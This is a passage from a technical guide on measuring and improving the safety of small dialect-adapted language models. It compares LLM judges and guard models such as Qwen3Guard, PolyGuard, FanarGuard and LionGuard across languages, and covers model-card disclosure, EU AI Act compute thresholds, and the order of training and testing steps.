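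Most answers in Zaghouani and colleagues' study were safe, so two careless raters who usually said "safe" would often agree. Chance agreement is about 60%, so agreement corrected for chance is (0.777 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40, or 0.44, which is only moderate.

The choice of judge can greatly change a model's apparent safety. For the same answers from Karnak, Qwen3Guard gave an ASR of 19.8% and PolyGuard 0.8%. PolyGuard was badly wrong, catching only 6.7% of the answers that the experts called unsafe. A judge that labelled everything safe would have agreed with the experts 57.6% of the time, almost as often as PolyGuard. A majority vote of the three guards didn't help, because the two weaker ones outvoted Qwen3Guard, and agreement with the experts fell to 67.8%.

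Qwen3Guard's figure may be somewhat too high. About half of the sample came from answers that at least one guard had flagged, and Qwen3Guard did most of the flagging, so unsafe answers that it missed were probably underrepresented. Its performance was also uneven. For child sexual exploitation, it caught 87.9% of the unsafe answers but raised so many false alarms that its accuracy, 70.8%, was lower than if it had labelled every answer safe. Its labels for whether an answer was a refusal matched the experts' only 72.6% of the time.

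Almost none of these answers were in dialect, so they can't show how well Qwen3Guard judges Egyptian or Moroccan text. For a model like NileChat, this is the larger gap. A judge that is weaker in dialect could also make a model look safer in dialect than in standard Arabic when it is no safer. If a model gave unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both standard Arabic and Moroccan, and the judge caught 90% of those answers in standard Arabic but 50% in Moroccan, the measured rates would be 9% and 5%.

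Automatic judges are least trustworthy on fluency, which a developer needs to measure to identify incoherent answers. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The judges' scores correlated moderately with the speakers' for grammar (0.46) and weakly for coherence (0.33). For the correctness of the Bashkir, the correlation was 0.16, which was not distinguishable from chance. On that criterion, the judges ranked a small GPT-2 model above a much larger Russian model that the native speakers preferred.

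#### Where to spend the human labels

Native speakers should label a sample for each dialect and script before anyone relies on a judge for it. They should also decide which answers are incoherent, and read the answers to locally harmful prompts, because a judge may not recognise the harm. Two people should label some of the same answers to check how well they agree. In *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), three crowdworkers labelled each text in a sample covering 16 languages, and agreement was only 0.46 on a scale similar to kappa. Zaghouani and colleagues' trained annotators reached 0.88 on their prompts, so clear definitions and training probably help a lot.

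A random sample is a poor way to find a judge's misses when unsafe answers are rare. Two hundred answers from a model with an ASR of 2% contain only about four unsafe ones. A better plan is to check everything the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. For example:

- The judge flags 40 of 1,000 answers, and native speakers confirm 30.
- They read 200 of the 960 unflagged answers and find 4 unsafe ones, or 2%.
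- Two per cent of 960 is about 19 missed answers.
- The corrected ASR is (30 + 19) ÷ 1,000, or 4.9%, compared with the judge's 4.0%.

The correction is uncertain. Finding four unsafe answers in a sample of 200 is compatible with 0.6% to 5% of all unflagged answers being unsafe, so the true total could be between roughly 35 and 78. If the release decision depends on where the total falls in that range, the team has to read more unflagged answers.

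### Adding a guard model

Training reduces the number of unsafe answers but rarely removes them all, so a developer who runs a chatbot can add a guard model. The guard can check the user's message before it reaches the chatbot (an input filter) and the reply before it reaches the user (an output filter). Most guards check a reply only once it is complete, but one version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the chatbot generates it and can stop a reply before it is finished.

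Guard models are now small enough to run beside a small chatbot. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B was an early example in 2024, and the smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters. This helps projects like NileChat, whose model is less than half the size of an 8-billion-parameter guard.

*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) introduces a guard for Arabic and English and compares it with other guards on five English benchmarks and their machine translations into Arabic. The table gives average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

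| Guard | Parameters | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FanarGuard, largest version | 4B | 83 | 82 |
| FanarGuard, smallest version | 0.4B | 83 | 81 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral) | 8B | 79 | 83 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 81 | 76 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 86 | 57 |

WildGuard is the best in English but one of the worst in Arabic. On another translated test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 79 in both languages, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 76 in both.

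These scores are a weak guide to performance on real answers. PolyGuard scores very well in the Arabic column, but a closely related version caught only 6.7% of the unsafe answers in Abdelnasser and colleagues' sample. Translated benchmarks may contain more blatant harm than Arabic models write. None of the benchmarks covers dialects separately.

A safety classifier's settings can matter more than its size. Qwen3Guard labels some texts "controversial", and the user decides whether to count these as unsafe. On a test of toxic prompts in Arabic, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 88 when controversial texts counted as unsafe and 44 otherwise.

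#### Guards in low-resource languages

Abdullahi and colleagues tested guards on conversations in ten African languages. In each conversation, an assistant either followed or broke a policy written in the same language.

| Guard | F1 in English | F1 in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard, 8B | 86.8 | 67.0 |
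| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 63.7 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58.3 | 60.9 |

The last three guards use fixed categories of harm instead of taking a policy as input, so the task was partly unfair to them. Even so, CultureGuard's 67.0 is poor, because a filter that flagged everything would score roughly 67 if about half of the final set breaks the policy. Each question produced one conversation that broke the policy and one that didn't. Error rates across the models also varied by language, from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja.

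*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a newer guard with 0.8 billion parameters, beats the much larger Qwen3Guard-4B across 17 languages, with an F1 of 83.1 against 78.1. But it misses 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

False alarms may bother users more. By its published error counts, HaloGuard 2.0 catches about 93% of harmful answers across all 17 languages and wrongly flags about 6% of harmless ones. If 1% of a service's answers were harmful, then out of 10,000 answers the guard would block about 93 of the 100 harmful ones and about 600 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The number of false alarms may be lower in practice, because everyday answers are probably easier to classify than those in the benchmark, but a developer should measure it on ordinary traffic before switching a filter on.

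#### Training a local filter

A team may do better with a filter trained on its own users' language. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for Singapore from about 26,000 texts, mostly comments from local forums and Reddit. On one local benchmark it scored 88 in Singlish, well above the commercial filters the team tested, but only 67 in Tamil. The local comments contributed most to its performance. Trained on them alone, the filter averaged 80.3, compared with 45.3 when trained only on public English data. Adding comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil lowered the scores, apparently because the translations lost some of the toxicity.

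LionGuard 2 retrains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, but it first sends every text to OpenAI to be turned into numbers. Anyone who chose a small model to keep data on their own hardware would lose that benefit.

Zaghouani and colleagues' results also support using local data. They fine-tuned MARBERTv2, a small Arabic model trained on about a billion dialect tweets, to separate safe from unsafe prompts. It scored 95 overall, while general chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 70 to 74 when given examples in the prompt. Its score of 96 in Egyptian may overstate its ability, because every Egyptian prompt outside adult content is unsafe, so the classifier could label those prompts correctly from dialect and topic alone. Its score of 85 in Moroccan is a more realistic expectation for a new dialect.

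FanarGuard adds a second score for whether an answer suits widely held norms in Arab societies. Fatehkia and colleagues give the example of an answer saying that frog meat is safe to eat, which may be true but conflicts with many readers' dietary rules. The norms also cover gender roles, minorities and religion, so blocking answers with low scores would restrict legitimate debate as well as offensive content. The two scores have separate thresholds, so a developer can filter for harm without using the cultural score.

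### Why a filter doesn't protect downloaded weights

Users of a hosted chatbot can reach the model only through the developer's server, where the filters run. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any filter. Shipping a filter with the weights would help well-meaning developers, but anyone else could leave it out with a line or two of code.

Since other people can download NileChat, most of its protection has to be in the weights, even though harmful fine-tuning can remove it. If a team finds serious failures it can't fix, a filter alone won't solve the problem, so the team can either offer the model only as a hosted service or delay releasing the weights until further training reduces the failures.

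### What the model card should disclose

NileChat's model card would be much more useful to a developer in Cairo if it included:

- the exact starting checkpoint, and whether it was a base or a chat model
- the teacher, what it wrote or translated, and roughly how much of the training text that makes up
- what the data filters looked for
- any safety training, including its languages and scripts
- counts of unsafe, refused and incoherent answers for each dialect and script, and the over-refusal rate
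- the judge, its agreement with native speakers in each language, and the system prompt used in testing
- harms, dialects and scripts that nobody has tested.

Reporting counts as well as percentages lets readers work out the uncertainty. An entry might give 42 unsafe answers to 700 harmful Moroccan prompts, or 6.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5% to 8.0%. An entry such as "Not tested in Latin letters" is also useful because a developer can see what to check next.

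### What European rules ask of those who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as complying with European copyright law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too, but rarely does. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a third of 10²³ applies instead. (For the most powerful models, those with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.)

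NileChat is well below the line. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. At a generous three tokens per word, its 98.57 billion words come to about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², more than six times as much. The threshold can't be lower than 3.3 × 10²² operations, because any starting model that counts as general-purpose used at least 10²³. Kakugo's fine-tuning uses far less compute still.

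The threshold is based on the size of a modification, which is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Even a little fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Most teams that adapt small models will therefore have no duty under these guidelines to check for such damage, and users depend on them to check voluntarily.

### The order of steps

For a base model such as NileChat's starting point:

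1. Write the test prompts with native speakers, and keep them out of all training data.
2. Test the teacher, the base model and, if there is one, its official chat version.
3. Teach the model the dialect, then to follow instructions.
4. Test it again. If a chat version exists, try adding its weight difference and compare the results.
5. Fine-tune on refusals and harmless look-alikes in each dialect and script, then use preference optimisation if the model refuses too much.
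6. Repeat all the tests, including one after harmless fine-tuning, and have native speakers check the judge.
7. Publish the results with the weights, or host the model behind filters if serious failures remain.

For an instruction-tuned model such as Granite:

1. Write the test prompts and run them on the teacher and the starting model, in English and in the new language.
2. Save the starting model's refusals to a separate set of harmful prompts, with its token probabilities.
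3. Adapt the model, mixing those saved examples into the training data.
4. Compare its English refusals with the starting model's, and repair any loss before working on the new language.
5. Extend the refusals to the new language with self-distillation, or with written examples if the model's own refusals are too weak to copy.
6. Run the same final tests as for a base model, and make the same choice between publishing the weights and hosting the model.
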